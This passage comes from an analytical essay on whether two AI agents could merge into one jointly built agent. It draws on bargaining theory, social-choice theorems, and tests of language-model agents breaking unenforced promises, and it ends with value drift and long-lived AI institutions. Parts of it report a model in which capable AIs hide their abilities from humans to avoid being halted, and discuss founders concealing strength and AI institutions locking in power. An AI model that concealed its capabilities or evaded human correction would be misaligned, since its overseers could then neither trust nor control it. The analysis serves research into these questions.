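A trusted third party could serve the founders, A and B, as a sheriff would serve Fearon's gunslingers. Suppose A and B each hand their resources to an agent D, which passes everything to the merged agent, C, once both have delivered. D must be strong enough to resist either founder, and once it holds all their resources, it has more to gain from cheating than A or B had.

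Mergers also leave fewer agents that could do D's job. If three equal blocs remain and two merge, the third will face a rival twice its size. It is therefore hardly neutral, because it has a reason to sabotage the merger or insist on joining it.

Dai suspected that mergers might stall when only two blocs are left, because there is no third party to vouch for either side. But he had in mind agents that rewrite their own goals and keep their resources, so each has to be convinced that the other's change is real. If two blocs jointly build a new agent and can both inspect it, they don't need anyone to vouch for it. His remark is therefore a good reason to expect the last merger to be harder, but it doesn't show that it's impossible.

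Joint construction works better because C can enforce the agreement in place of a third party. Suppose A and B own 50 units each, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the resources. If A gives 30 units to B, A has 20 left against B's 80, so A's chance falls to 0.2. If A gives the 30 units to C instead, and C opposes whoever breaks the agreement, B's 50 units face A's 20 and C's 30. B's chance of winning is still 0.5, so it gains nothing by stopping the transfers there.

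This works only if C can fight effectively with what it has received and B doesn't secretly control it. If B hid a flaw in C that lets B take command, B effectively has 80 units again. Joint construction therefore moves most of the danger from the transfer to C's design and construction. Inspecting the source code would help, but the founders would also have to check the hardware that runs it. Small transfers would limit A's losses if a flaw appeared early, but they wouldn't reveal a flaw that took effect only after C held everything.

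### Vital assets that come in one piece

Matched small transfers fail when a single asset can decide a war and its owner can't hand it over in parts. The asset might be the only factory that makes advanced chips or the control center for a satellite network. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon argues that one of the main reasons was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more.

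Fearon also showed that this problem can cause a war only if the smallest possible transfer makes a side's chance of winning jump. In Powell's version, where war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the jump has to be at least d / (1 − d) to make fighting certain between patient rivals. That is 25 percentage points if war would destroy a fifth of the prize, but only about 2 points if it would destroy 2%. Powell thought large jumps less plausible than small ones for natural barriers such as rivers and mountains, but a chip factory could matter much more to an AI than a mountain pass does to an army.

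Powell argued that the two sides could toss a coin for such an asset, so being unable to share it doesn't explain why they fight. If the asset is the whole prize of 100, a fair toss is worth 50 to each side on average, compared with 40 from fighting. But as with Dai's die, the loser could attack anyway. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court afterward.

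Hostages become much less useful in this situation. Suppose that once B received the vital asset, it would win a fight with probability 0.95, which makes fighting worth 85 to B. B's share of the merger is worth 50, so a hostage would have to be worth more than 35 to deter it. B would have to give up most of its share before A gave up anything, which would leave B exposed instead of A.

A third party can safely hold the asset only if it wouldn't use the asset to conquer both founders. Even a small agent could become dangerous with it, so the founders would have to be very confident about that agent's goal. If only two blocs remain, there is no third party to hold the asset.

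Joint construction might still work, because the asset can go directly from A to C without ever belonging to B. But all the danger then comes at once, and A can't test C with small transfers first. The founders could reduce the danger by dividing control of an asset they can't physically divide. For example, they could fit the chip factory with locks that open only when A and B both agree. After testing C, they could replace those with locks that only C can open. This works if neither founder can break the locks before the other responds. A could also disable the asset before transferring it, but if the asset protects A, B would have to give up something comparable at the same time.

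### Promises with and without enforcement

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether AI agents keep their promises when they could gain by breaking them. In their game, CT-Bench, two language-model agents, Red and Blue, cross a board of 16 squares. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of that color, but apart from two green chips each, Red starts with only red chips and Blue with only blue ones. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

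Players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but nothing forces them to pay. An agent that has already received help can therefore save its chips by breaking its promise, much as B can keep its resources after A has transferred its own.

Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, with each model playing against a copy of itself. On average, players failed to honor 32% of their promises. The rate was 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 94% for the smallest Qwen model. Some of these failures were accidental, because a player could run out of chips before it had to hand them over.

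Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate contracts before the game started. In one version, a program enforced the terms, and a player that couldn't deliver a promised chip scored zero. The players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal 79% of the time, compared with 61% without a contract.

Another version left the contract in ordinary language and had a separate model judge whether it covered each move. On the same boards, both players finished only 46% of the time, worse than with no contract. The agents promised each other about as many squares as under the program but then made fewer additional deals, often because they thought the contract was enough.

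On boards where Red could finish alone and Blue couldn't, enforced contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% but did not significantly change Red's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to spot deals that would have benefited both players. If stronger AIs also gained nothing from binding agreements, they would have little reason to merge.

A third kind of contract is closer to a merger, because the players agreed to share the points they earned for finishing. These contracts were often one-sided. On 39% of the boards where Red could finish alone, the contract required only one player to give points to the other.

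The enforced contracts worked because the researchers controlled the board. Two blocs with no authority above them would have to build their own enforcer, a step the experiment left out. The experiment also covered only single games between identical models, mostly with one run per board, and none of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. It does show that some models often break unenforced promises while others almost never do, so a founder can't safely assume that its partner will keep its word just because the partner is an AI.

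### When one side is getting stronger

Founders may also gain power at different speeds while they negotiate. Mohseni's *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models a related problem between humans and AI. In the model, humans and an AI first reach an agreement, and humans then either halt the AI's development or let it continue. If they halt it, both sides keep what they have. If they let it continue, the AI becomes stronger and less dependent on humans, and the two sides bargain again.

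Suppose humans can halt an AI's development, which would leave each side with 30. Continuing would produce 100, but the AI would gain enough bargaining power to leave humans with only 20. Humans would therefore halt, and the two sides would get 60 in total instead of 100. If the AI could bind itself in advance to giving humans 35, they would let it continue, and it would get 65. Mohseni proves that when the AI can make such a commitment, humans no longer halt its development in cases where continuing could benefit both sides.

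He adds that the commitment has to bind a party that may later outthink whatever enforces it. Humans would also have to negotiate its terms, and would get worse ones once the AI was stronger. He concludes that such a commitment is most likely to work if the two sides make it while humans still have leverage.

Mohseni also finds that an AI may hide its abilities if humans would halt it once they knew about them. In his model, every highly capable AI does this when it would lose less by hiding than it can expect to gain by continuing, whether or not its goals match human ones. A founder has a similar reason to hide its strength if it expects its rival to attack as soon as the founder looks too strong. But a founder that wants a larger weight in C's goal has a reason to display its strength.

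Mohseni's model is about humans and an AI, so it doesn't predict what two AIs would do. His assumption that one side becomes far more capable than the other may not hold for two AIs. They could also build an enforcer at least as capable as themselves, while humans who had fallen behind might not be able to. But his reasoning about timing still applies if A expects B to overtake it. A should want to merge early, while it can still insist on a good weight, and B should want to wait. A's threat to attack before B gets stronger gives B a reason not to wait too long. As Fearon noted, a rising state can also avoid an attack by giving away some of its new strength.

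### How much risk a founder would accept

Even a small chance of being cheated can rule out a merger if the founders have a good alternative. Suppose that a successful merger is worth 50 to A, being cheated during it leaves A with 10, and a treaty is worth 45 after the cost of monitoring. If q is the chance that B cheats, A prefers the merger when

50 × (1 − q) + 10 × q > 45

This holds only if q is below 12.5%. If better monitoring raises the value of the treaty to 49, the limit falls to 2.5%.

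The calculation assumes that A won't regret the compromise after an honest merger. The loss from being cheated also depends on the offence–defence balance, or how hard it is to take resources compared with protecting them. If A could defend its remaining resources well enough to keep 40 after being cheated, it would accept a q of up to 50% when the treaty is worth 45, and up to 10% when the treaty is worth 49.

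The tools that make a merger safer also make treaties easier to monitor, so they reduce q, the chance of being cheated, but also lower the risk that A should accept. If better inspection cut q from 10% to 5% but also raised the value of the treaty from 45 to 49, A would merge before the improvement but refuse after it.

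## Whether a compromise between different goals stays acceptable

The limit on how much risk A would accept depended on A never regretting an honest merger. Suppose that A and B have handed everything to C without cheating, that all of C's subagents do what C wants, and that C pursues exactly the mixture of telescopes and rice the founders agreed on. The merger could still break up if one founder, or whatever remains of it, later finds the terms unacceptable.

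### Why the compromise is usually a weighted sum

The main support for the weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) states it in a form that suits a jointly built agent. Suppose that C and both founders each maximize expected utility, and that C is indifferent between two options whenever both founders are (Pareto indifference). Then C's utility function must be a weighted sum of the founders' functions, plus a constant that never affects a choice. The same weights apply in every situation.

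An example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose C tried to be fair by maximizing the smaller of its two totals. C can have 10 telescopes and 10 tonnes of rice for certain, or toss a coin for either 20 telescopes and no rice or 20 tonnes of rice and no telescopes. A expects 10 telescopes either way and B expects 10 tonnes of rice, so neither minds which option C takes. But C would insist on the certain option, because its smaller total would be 10 with that option and 0 after the toss. A weighted sum gives both options the same expected value, whatever the weights. People who care about fairness may side with C, but A and B care only about telescopes and rice.

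The theorem does not determine the weights, so we can take them as given, whether the founders bargained over them or drew lots. A more serious limit is that it assumes the founders and C all assign the same probabilities to events.

### Founders who disagree about the facts

Suppose C can convert a plain that now yields 6 telescopes and 6 tonnes of rice. The converted plain would yield 10 telescopes and no rice if the next decade is dry, or 10 tonnes of rice and no telescopes if it is wet. A is 90% sure of a dry decade and B is 90% sure of a wet one. A expects 9 telescopes instead of 6, and B expects 9 tonnes of rice instead of 6, so both want C to go ahead.

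With equal weights, C can't agree with them. If it gives a dry decade the probability p, the conversion is worth

0.5 × 10p + 0.5 × 10(1 − p) = 5

The plain is worth 6 as it stands, so C rejects a plan that both founders want, whatever value of p it uses.

Mongin (1995) proved in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* that the difficulty is general. If the founders' probabilities and utilities differ enough, an agent with a single utility function and set of probabilities can respect their unanimous preferences only through some form of dictatorship, in which one founder's views prevail. Under a stronger unanimity condition, no such agent exists unless the founders share their goals or their beliefs. Both results rely on technical assumptions, and compromise is possible in some cases that don't meet them.

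Mongin himself doubted that a planner should respect this kind of agreement, which he called "spurious unanimity" in a paper written in 1997 (Mongin 2016). A and B agree on the plain only because their disagreements about the weather and about what is worth producing cancel out. *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) describes the natural fix, which is to weaken the unanimity condition so that it excludes such cases.

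*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that founders can also agree because each lacks what the other knows. Suppose A knows that the rock under a planned dam is porous, and B knows that heavy rain is coming. Neither condition alone would endanger the dam, so both approve it. C has both founders' records and knows the dam will fail. C should then overrule them, and they would be glad it did.

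The weather case is different because A and B know each other's forecasts and still disagree. Mongin's objection is about what a good planner ought to do, whereas a founder deciding whether to merge uses its own probabilities to estimate how well it will do. If A and B could choose between a C that rejects the conversion and a C that accepts it, both would choose the C that accepts it.

### How an efficient agreement shifts the weights

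Critch worked out what a merged agent must do for its founders' agreement to be efficient, or Pareto optimal. An agreement is efficient if no other agreement would be better for one founder without being worse for the other. He dropped the requirement that the merged agent judge everything by one set of probabilities.

In his example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the robot will see a red cake, and Bob is 90% sure that it will see a green one. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet even though neither cares about the color itself. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove that no robot that puts fixed weights on Alice's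 and Bob's goals can give both an expected value of 27.

The general rule follows in two steps. Let w_A and w_B be the starting weights. Critch shows that every efficient plan maximizes

w_A × E_A[U_A] + w_B × E_B[U_B]

for some choice of weights. Here E_A[U_A] is the utility that A expects by A's own probabilities, and E_B[U_B] is the same for B.

Now consider the different records of observations that C might have by some later date. A's expected utility is the sum, over all possible records h, of the probability A gives to h multiplied by what A expects if h occurs. Since C can plan separately for each record, it should respond to h by maximizing

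w_A × P_A(h) × E_A[U_A | h] + w_B × P_B(h) × E_B[U_B | h]

Each founder's weight is now its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what actually happened. An efficient C therefore gives more and more weight to the goal of whichever founder predicted better.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and an event can happen once a year. Each year, A gives it a probability of 0.8 and B gives it 0.2, and both treat the years as independent. The table shows what C does if the event happens three years in a row.

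| Events so far | Probability A gave this record | Probability B gave this record | Odds in A's favor | A's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, but C updates how much each founder's goal counts as well as its forecasts. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, show that an efficient C behaves as if a hidden coin flip had decided at the start which founder was right about both the world and the correct goal. If the founders have the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to any given record, so the weights stay fixed, as Harsanyi's are.

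B would sign this agreement willingly. Before the three years begin, A and B each expect their own weight to be 83% on average at the end. B also thinks the run of events in the table has less than a 1% chance of happening. Critch stresses that he doesn't assume the shift in weight. Founders who refused it would be turning down an improvement they both wanted.

Efficiency alone doesn't make an agreement acceptable. Critch notes that a plan to serve one founder and ignore the other is efficient. For an agreement to be acceptable, each founder also has to do better than it would without a deal. A founder may misreport its beliefs to get better terms, just as it may exaggerate its strength.

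The result also assumes that each founder knows the other's beliefs and has decided not to change its own. If A thinks B has evidence that A lacks, A should want it before betting, and might give up some weight to get it. AIs that share evidence easily may therefore have few disagreements left to bet on. Pitis adds that the bets produce a poor overall outcome if C knows more than its founders did, and suggests putting effort into reconciling their beliefs.

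### Founders who differ in patience

Founders who agree about every fact can still value the future differently. Suppose A's discount factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.5, so a gain one period away is worth 90% of an immediate gain to A and 50% to B. C gives A and B equal weight. Both founders value electricity, and C can produce either 10 units now or 14 units one period later.

A would wait, because 14 × 0.9 is 12.6, which is more than 10. B would take the 10, because 14 × 0.5 is 7. C averages 12.6 and 7 to get 9.8, so it would also take the 10.

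If both options are one period further away, the 10 units are worth 9 to A and 5 to B, which averages 7. The 14 units are worth 11.34 to A and 3.5 to B, which averages 7.42, so C plans to wait. But when the period has passed, C again faces a choice between 10 units now and 14 a period later, and takes the 10. C changes its mind even though A and B never do, because B's interest in distant gains fades faster than A's, which gives A more influence over C's long-range plans.

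Jackson and Yariv use a similar example in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (working paper 2011, journal version 2015). They prove that a weighted sum produces such reversals whenever members of a group value consumption in the same way but differ in patience. More generally, they prove that any way of combining the members' utility functions that respects unanimity and never produces reversals must follow one member's preferences.

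Jackson and Yariv also had people in a laboratory choose for others with different discount factors. About three quarters chose the earlier gain when it was close but would have waited for the later one if both had been further off. Fewer than 2% chose consistently.

Reversals can leave an agent much worse off. In an example from Pitis, an agent can work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5, and the part of the agent that enjoys it has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing today and working forever after is worth 3.20, slightly more than the 3.00 from working every day, so the agent plays today and plans to start work tomorrow. But it does the same calculation every day, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

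Millner and Heal (2016) point out in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that Jackson and Yariv's theorem assumes the group uses the same weights whenever it makes a decision. The reversals disappear if the weights depend on the calendar date, with each founder's weight proportional to its starting weight multiplied by its discount factor once for every period that has passed.

After one period, A and B have weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5, or about 64% and 36%. When C reaches the choice between 10 units now and 14 later, the 14 units are worth 0.643 × 12.6 + 0.357 × 7 = 10.6, so C waits, as it had planned. The table shows what B gives up to keep C's choices consistent.

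| Periods since the merger | A's weight | B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64.3% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

At the start, B loses very little from this by its own standards, because it values a gain ten periods away at only a thousandth of the same gain today. But if B still existed in the tenth period and cared about the periods ahead, it would find that C almost ignored its interests.

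Millner and Heal illustrate the issue with twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who treated every date alike would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada to make their shares equal again. Millner and Heal think most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already benefited from her earlier spending.

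The twins also show how separate ownership can avoid the problem. The planner can give each sister her half and leave, and neither needs to promise the other anything. A and B can likewise split divisible resources, but the conflict remains for things they have to share, such as the timing of a single large project. Differing patience is therefore only a modest reason to keep divisible resources separate, since the merged agent C can get the same result by keeping separate accounts.

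Pitis questions whether the original bargain should bind everyone who comes later, since preferences change and people shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' wishes forever. He proposes that the agent gradually forget old weights. He tested this on a version of the work-and-play example in which the agent's preferences shift over ten days from immediate play to occasional play. Because it let later preferences count, one version of the rule gave the first day's decision-maker 3.105, about 3% less than the 3.200 it would have received if its plan had lasted forever.

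### Why a founder would want to reopen the deal

The founders can plan for differences in belief and patience, but they may not foresee other changes. If they set their weights according to who would win a war, a weapon invented later may change who would have won. Under a treaty, the side that owned the weapon could demand better terms. After a full merger, C would own it, so the change would matter only if someone loyal to one founder could get control of it.

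New information has a similar effect. Once the event has happened three times, B's side knows it has lost the bet and has nothing more to gain from the agreement. Critch and Russell say that making such bets explicit could lead to more successful negotiations, provided both sides stay willing to uphold the contract after the bets are settled. Their theorem doesn't show that both sides would stay willing.

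New opportunities can be just as disruptive, even if the weights stay the same. C originally planted rice in the valley, where each plot could yield 10 tonnes of rice or hold 2 telescopes. Suppose a new design lets each valley plot hold 12 telescopes. With equal weights, the telescopes are now worth 6 and the rice 5, so C builds telescopes everywhere. It ends up with 44 telescopes and no rice, whereas B would have had 12 tonnes of rice if it had never dealt with A.

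If the founders had given rice a weight of 0.55, C would have kept the valleys planted, but they would have needed to foresee the invention to choose that weight. They could also have guaranteed B a minimum amount of rice. C would then no longer maximize a weighted sum, so it would lose one of the properties Harsanyi assumed, but B would have less reason to regret the merger.

Whether regret leads to a breakup depends on what the unhappy side could get by leaving. Suppose C controls 100 units and each founder's utility is the logarithm of its share. C then does best by dividing the units in proportion to the weights. If B could still leave with 15 units after the damage of a split, it would stay after one event, when its share is 20, but leave after two, when its share is 5.9.

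The founders could prevent this by agreeing that neither share will ever fall below 15. Each would then hold 76 units on average after the three years, instead of 83. That is still much more than the 50 it would get from fixed weights. So the ability to leave makes the efficient bargain less valuable, but it doesn't rule out a merger.

### Founders who no longer exist

The best answer to all of this is that only a party that still exists can reopen a deal. In the merger Dai described, the founders give up all their assets. If they also shut down, B won't be there to object when its weight falls to 1.5%. C would see no reason to restore B's share, because the shifting weights are part of its own goal.

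B could accept this in advance. An agent that cares only about rice loses nothing it values by shutting down if it expects C to produce more rice than it could, and that expectation already accounts for the outcomes in which it loses the bet. So the chance of a lopsided compromise is not, by itself, a reason to refuse a merger or to expect one to break up.

Human unions are a poor guide to mergers between AIs, because the people always survive a union, while two AIs could merge and leave no one who remembers being separate. When Norway entered a union with Sweden in 1814, it kept its own constitution, parliament and army. In 1905, after a dispute over whether Norway could have its own consuls abroad, its parliament declared the union over, and Sweden accepted this after negotiations. Scotland's parliament voted itself out of existence in 1707, but there were still Scots, and in 2014 about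 45% of voters in Scotland chose independence.

But the answer fails if something that still has B's goals can act on them. Critch and Russell acknowledge that principals usually continue to exist while their agent works, but leave modeling this to future research. They were mainly concerned with two nations that might share a powerful AI instead of racing to build separate ones. The nations would still have governments, armies and citizens after the AI started work, so the theorem leaves out an important part of the case that motivated it. The same problem arises if A and B are AIs that belong to companies or states, because their owners can take back what the AIs gave away.

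B can also survive as a faction inside C. If the founders fuse their minds instead of designing a new one, the parts that came from B may keep favoring rice. C may also employ the subagents that ran B's farms because they know the land. If B trained them to maximize rice, they could use their position to resist when C replaces the rice with telescopes.

Assets that B keeps matter even more, because a faction that owns nothing can complain but can't leave. Some precautions against betrayal during the handover make it easier for a losing founder to back out. Suppose the founders transfer their resources in 50 weekly slices. This makes cheating unprofitable but also keeps both founders running and able to fight for about a year. If C starts settling bets during that time and B loses badly, B will stop transferring and ask for new terms. The founders can avoid this by starting the bets only after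 both have shut down.

Some founders wouldn't want to shut down. An em would probably want to survive, and an AI that wasn't sure it had described its goal correctly might want to stay and correct C's mistakes. If C still controls all the resources, surviving founders are only advisers. If they can overrule C or withdraw what they contributed, the result is closer to a federation, and it can break up when their interests diverge.

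A founder that has shut down also can't defend the compromise. Millner and Heal describe a nation that discovers oil and lets each generation decide how much to extract. Earlier generations have no say in later decisions, so each new generation applies its own weights. If later versions of C did the same, no founder would be there to object. Shutting down therefore protects the compromise from its founders but leaves it dependent on C's ability to prevent unintended changes in its own goal.

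### What the theorems prove about AIs

The mathematics is not in much doubt, since Harsanyi's theorem holds for agents that satisfy its conditions and Critch derived his result from basic facts about probability and geometry. It is less clear that these theorems apply to real AIs, which may not have consistent probabilities or, as the earlier tests of language models suggest, utility functions that guide their behavior. Critch acknowledges that specifying a utility function to a machine is very difficult, and that in practice the machine would have to learn each party's goals and beliefs in a way that doesn't reward dishonesty.

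His model also sharply separates the machine from its environment, which he calls highly inappropriate for a machine that others can copy or simulate, such as an AI. For example, A could run a copy of C to learn how C would settle a bet, then use that knowledge in the negotiations.

A looser version of the argument may apply to AIs without utility functions. People bet on elections without assigning a number to every outcome, and two AIs that disagree about the future could both like a deal that gives more to whichever turns out to be right. They might also disagree about when to use shared resources. But exact odds, such as 64 to 1, require exact probabilities, and weights that depend on the date require known discount factors. Desai and colleagues built a simple agent that shifts its weights as the theorem requires. This shows that a machine can follow the rule, but not that real founders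 would choose it.

Shifting weights also make it harder to tell whether C is keeping the agreement when nobody can check its goal against a formula. If B's old subagents saw C growing almost no rice, they might not be able to tell whether B had lost a bet or C had never given rice its agreed weight.

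## Whether a merged system's values would drift or its institutions decay

Once A and B have shut down, only C protects their compromise. Even if nobody cheated, the weights suited both founders, and no subagent set out to rob C, C could end up serving a goal that neither founder chose. Its goal could change by accident as it learns and rewrites itself, or subagents that are good at gathering resources could multiply until they outnumber those that grow rice and build telescopes. C could also keep its goal but become too rigid to pursue it well, with no rival to take its place.

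### How a goal could change by accident

C has to keep learning, if only to farm new land and repair new machines. Whether learning could change its goal depends partly on how it stores the goal. If the goal is a formula in a separate part of its memory, new facts change only C's beliefs about how to get telescopes and rice. Human values don't seem to work like that. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, describe them as a combination of rules of thumb, intuitions and patterns of thought spread through the mind. If C's goal were spread out in the same way, learning about farming could also change what it wanted.

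A separate formula has a weakness too, because it refers to things in the world, and C's ideas about those things change. Suppose C discovers that a cloud of a million tiny satellites can photograph distant planets. The formula doesn't specify whether the cloud counts as one telescope, a million or none. If C counts a million, it will stop growing rice, even though the formula is still the one B agreed to.

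Each time C rewrites itself, its goal might change. Suppose it does so once a year, with a 0.1% chance of changing its goal each time. C then has a 37% chance of still having its original goal after 1,000 years, and almost no chance after 10,000. To have a 99% chance after a million rewrites, it would have to cut the risk of each one to about one in 100 million.

Selection among subagents can change what a system does even if its central goal stays the same. Suppose 1% of C's subagents develop a slight preference for expanding their own operations and pass it on to the subagents they train. If their group grows 5% a year while the rest grow 4%, they will make up half of the total after about 480 years. C could cause this unintentionally just by giving more computers to whichever operations were growing fastest.

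Selection works only on differences that subagents pass on. Finnveden and colleagues point out that biological evolution relies on errors in copying DNA, and that software can avoid copying errors almost entirely. C's subagents would still differ because they had done different work, but C could limit this by resetting them. Selection might also favor no particular values if AIs were equally good at gathering resources whatever they ultimately wanted. A subagent that wanted as much rice as possible in a thousand years would have as much reason to expand now as one that simply liked expanding.

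But C might create the differences itself by running an internal market like that of Qi and colleagues, which replaces bankrupt agents with altered copies of the richest. Unless C's prices reward exactly what the founders wanted, such a market would select for subagents that are good at getting money.

### Hanson on systems that rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that people weighing the costs and benefits of global governance have overlooked the risk of decay. Some kinds of systems become rigid with age and die, while others keep improving, and he asked why.

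One of his examples of decay is software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, parts that were once independent come to rely on one another. Suppose each change forces 0.5 further changes on average. Those force 0.25 more, and so on, for a total of 2 changes including the first. If years of additions raise the 0.5 to 0.9, the total becomes 10, and at 1 the changes never end. Programmers can restructure the code to make it flexible again for a while, but Hanson noted that they almost always discard large systems eventually and write new ones.

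Hanson thought legal codes also stiffen, though rulers occasionally simplify them, as Justinian did with Roman law. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, and empires rise and fall. Every organism dies, but life on Earth as a whole has kept accumulating innovations, and industries with many different firms keep improving. Innovation drops sharply when a few firms dominate an industry. Hanson thought strict, globally coordinated regulation could have the same effect, and gave nuclear power as an example.

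In most of these examples, the thing that decays is part of a larger population that replaces it. A bad program lasts until somebody writes a better one. C would be the whole population, so there would be nobody outside it to write a replacement.

Hanson left open whether a world government would rot. He ended by asking whether global governance is more like an open industry or a single organism, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent rot. A reader suggested that centralized systems last when their parts can succeed and fail independently, so that the surviving parts can replace the failed ones. C could organize itself that way, but it would still have to recognize which parts had failed.

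### What the studies of states and firms measured

Hanson later added a link to research on ancient states. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues examined 324 states from before 1800 using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply over its first two centuries and then leveled off.

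Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) explains that a person's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years. It reports that the risk for societies followed a similar pattern in Europe, the Americas and China. According to the website Resilience, a second database, of 291 societies, gave similar results. Even a risk that has leveled off can be high. At a constant risk of 0.5% a year, a state would have less than a 1% chance of lasting another thousand years.

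The results depend on what counts as the end of a state. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp 2024) describes the database that Kemp and his colleagues used, in which an end date can mark a full collapse, a new ruling dynasty or a change in the form of government, such as Rome's change from a republic to an empire. The dates reflect rough agreement among experts. Kemp also describes an earlier study of 42 empires that found no aging, meaning that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200.

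The analysis doesn't establish why older states were more fragile. The researchers suggest environmental damage and growing inequality as possible causes, and conquests, coups and droughts as triggers. Some of these have no clear counterpart in C, which would have no neighbor to conquer it and whose subagents wouldn't resent inequality if they shared its goal. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) reports that the team left out recent states partly because modern states work in fundamentally different ways, and an institution made of AIs would differ even more.

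Hanson's evidence on firms is weaker. He cited *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015), which found that a firm's risk of dying doesn't depend on its age. Among more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009, about half disappeared within a decade, whatever their age. A company counted as dead when it stopped reporting its sales. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45% of the deaths, while bankruptcy and liquidation caused 8%, so the study measures how long companies stay separate better than it measures decay. Hanson's claim that firms rot relies on other research, which found that older firms grow more slowly. But a firm can also grow slowly because it has already won most of its customers.

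Software may be the closest comparison, since C would itself be software. C might understand its own code much better than human programmers understand theirs, and so find it easier to restructure. Hanson's examples don't show whether C could restructure its code faster than the connections between its parts multiplied.

### How an institution might keep its goal for millions of years

Finnveden and colleagues make the strongest case that a system like C could avoid both drift and collapse. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would build such institutions.

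They first argue that A and B could leave C whole stored minds instead of a text. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about modern technologies, because they didn't write down enough of their views. But before A and B shut down, an AI could discuss borderline cases with them at length, and C could later ask a stored copy of that AI whether a cloud of satellites counts as a telescope.

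The next step is error correction, which protects the stored minds from damage. The simplest method is to keep several copies of each piece of data and go by the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of eleven is wrong less than once in two billion times. C could protect its calculations by running each step several times on different machines. These methods assume that errors occur independently. A meteor that hits a data center destroys every copy inside it, so C would also have to spread copies around the world and replace any it lost.

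Storing a goal perfectly doesn't stop the AIs that act on it from drifting, because they have to learn. Finnveden and colleagues propose that C settle each difficult question by starting a fresh copy of a stored mind and telling it only what it needs to know. The order of the arguments might sway the copy, so C could start several copies, brief them differently and have them compare their conclusions. C would regularly reset ordinary subagents to a state it had tested. Where a job required long experience, less experienced copies would supervise the work and block anything catastrophic.

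Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already has uncontested military and economic power, and that its loyal AIs far outnumber everyone else. They say the fates of past regimes may therefore be a poor guide to its own.

| What ended past regimes | Why it might not end an AI institution |
|---|---|
| Invasion, or the example of richer neighbors | A world institution has no neighbors |
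| Leaders died, and their successors had other views | AIs needn't age, and copies can replace any that are lost |
| New technologies favored groups with other values | No rival is close enough in power for an invention to matter |
| Coups and revolts | Loyal AIs hold every vital post |

The first and third answers work only for an institution that has no serious rival. If mergers stopped at two blocs, each could still lose a war or fall behind because it refused to change. The argument therefore supports the survival of a completed singleton much better than that of a bloc.

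Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could preserve a record of its values and resist enemies, but less sure that its AIs would stay loyal. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they can't identify and exclude every source. A merged system couldn't test a subagent on every experience it might have, because simulating years of work takes a lot of computing and some situations are hard to fake. Some argument might also change the mind of every copy that heard it. Meeting a powerful alien civilization could disrupt even an otherwise perfectly stable institution.

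Their remedy for dangerous arguments is to avoid them. In the extreme case, the institution would stop all progress in philosophy and technology so that it never faced a question its founders hadn't considered. They are especially confident that a civilization could last millions of years on Earth because it could do so even if it stagnated completely.

That answer protects C's goal by accepting something close to the rot Hanson feared. A stagnant C would never learn to grow more rice on the same land, so the founders would have to count the lost progress as a drawback. A less extreme C could let some subagents do research while others that had spent less time on the topic approved each new design. It would improve more slowly than an open industry, but selection would also have less variety to act on.

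C wouldn't need all these protections at the start. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could begin with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to secure a few centuries more.

### Tests on today's agents

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) tested how well AI agents keep a goal over long tasks, using the simulated investment fund that Menon and colleagues later adapted. They gave four language models a goal of either high profit or low emissions, then sent them news and emails that favored the other goal. Their drift score compares an agent with one that faced no such pressure. If the agent without pressure puts 80% of its budget into stocks that fit its goal and the pressured agent puts in 60%, the score is 0.2.

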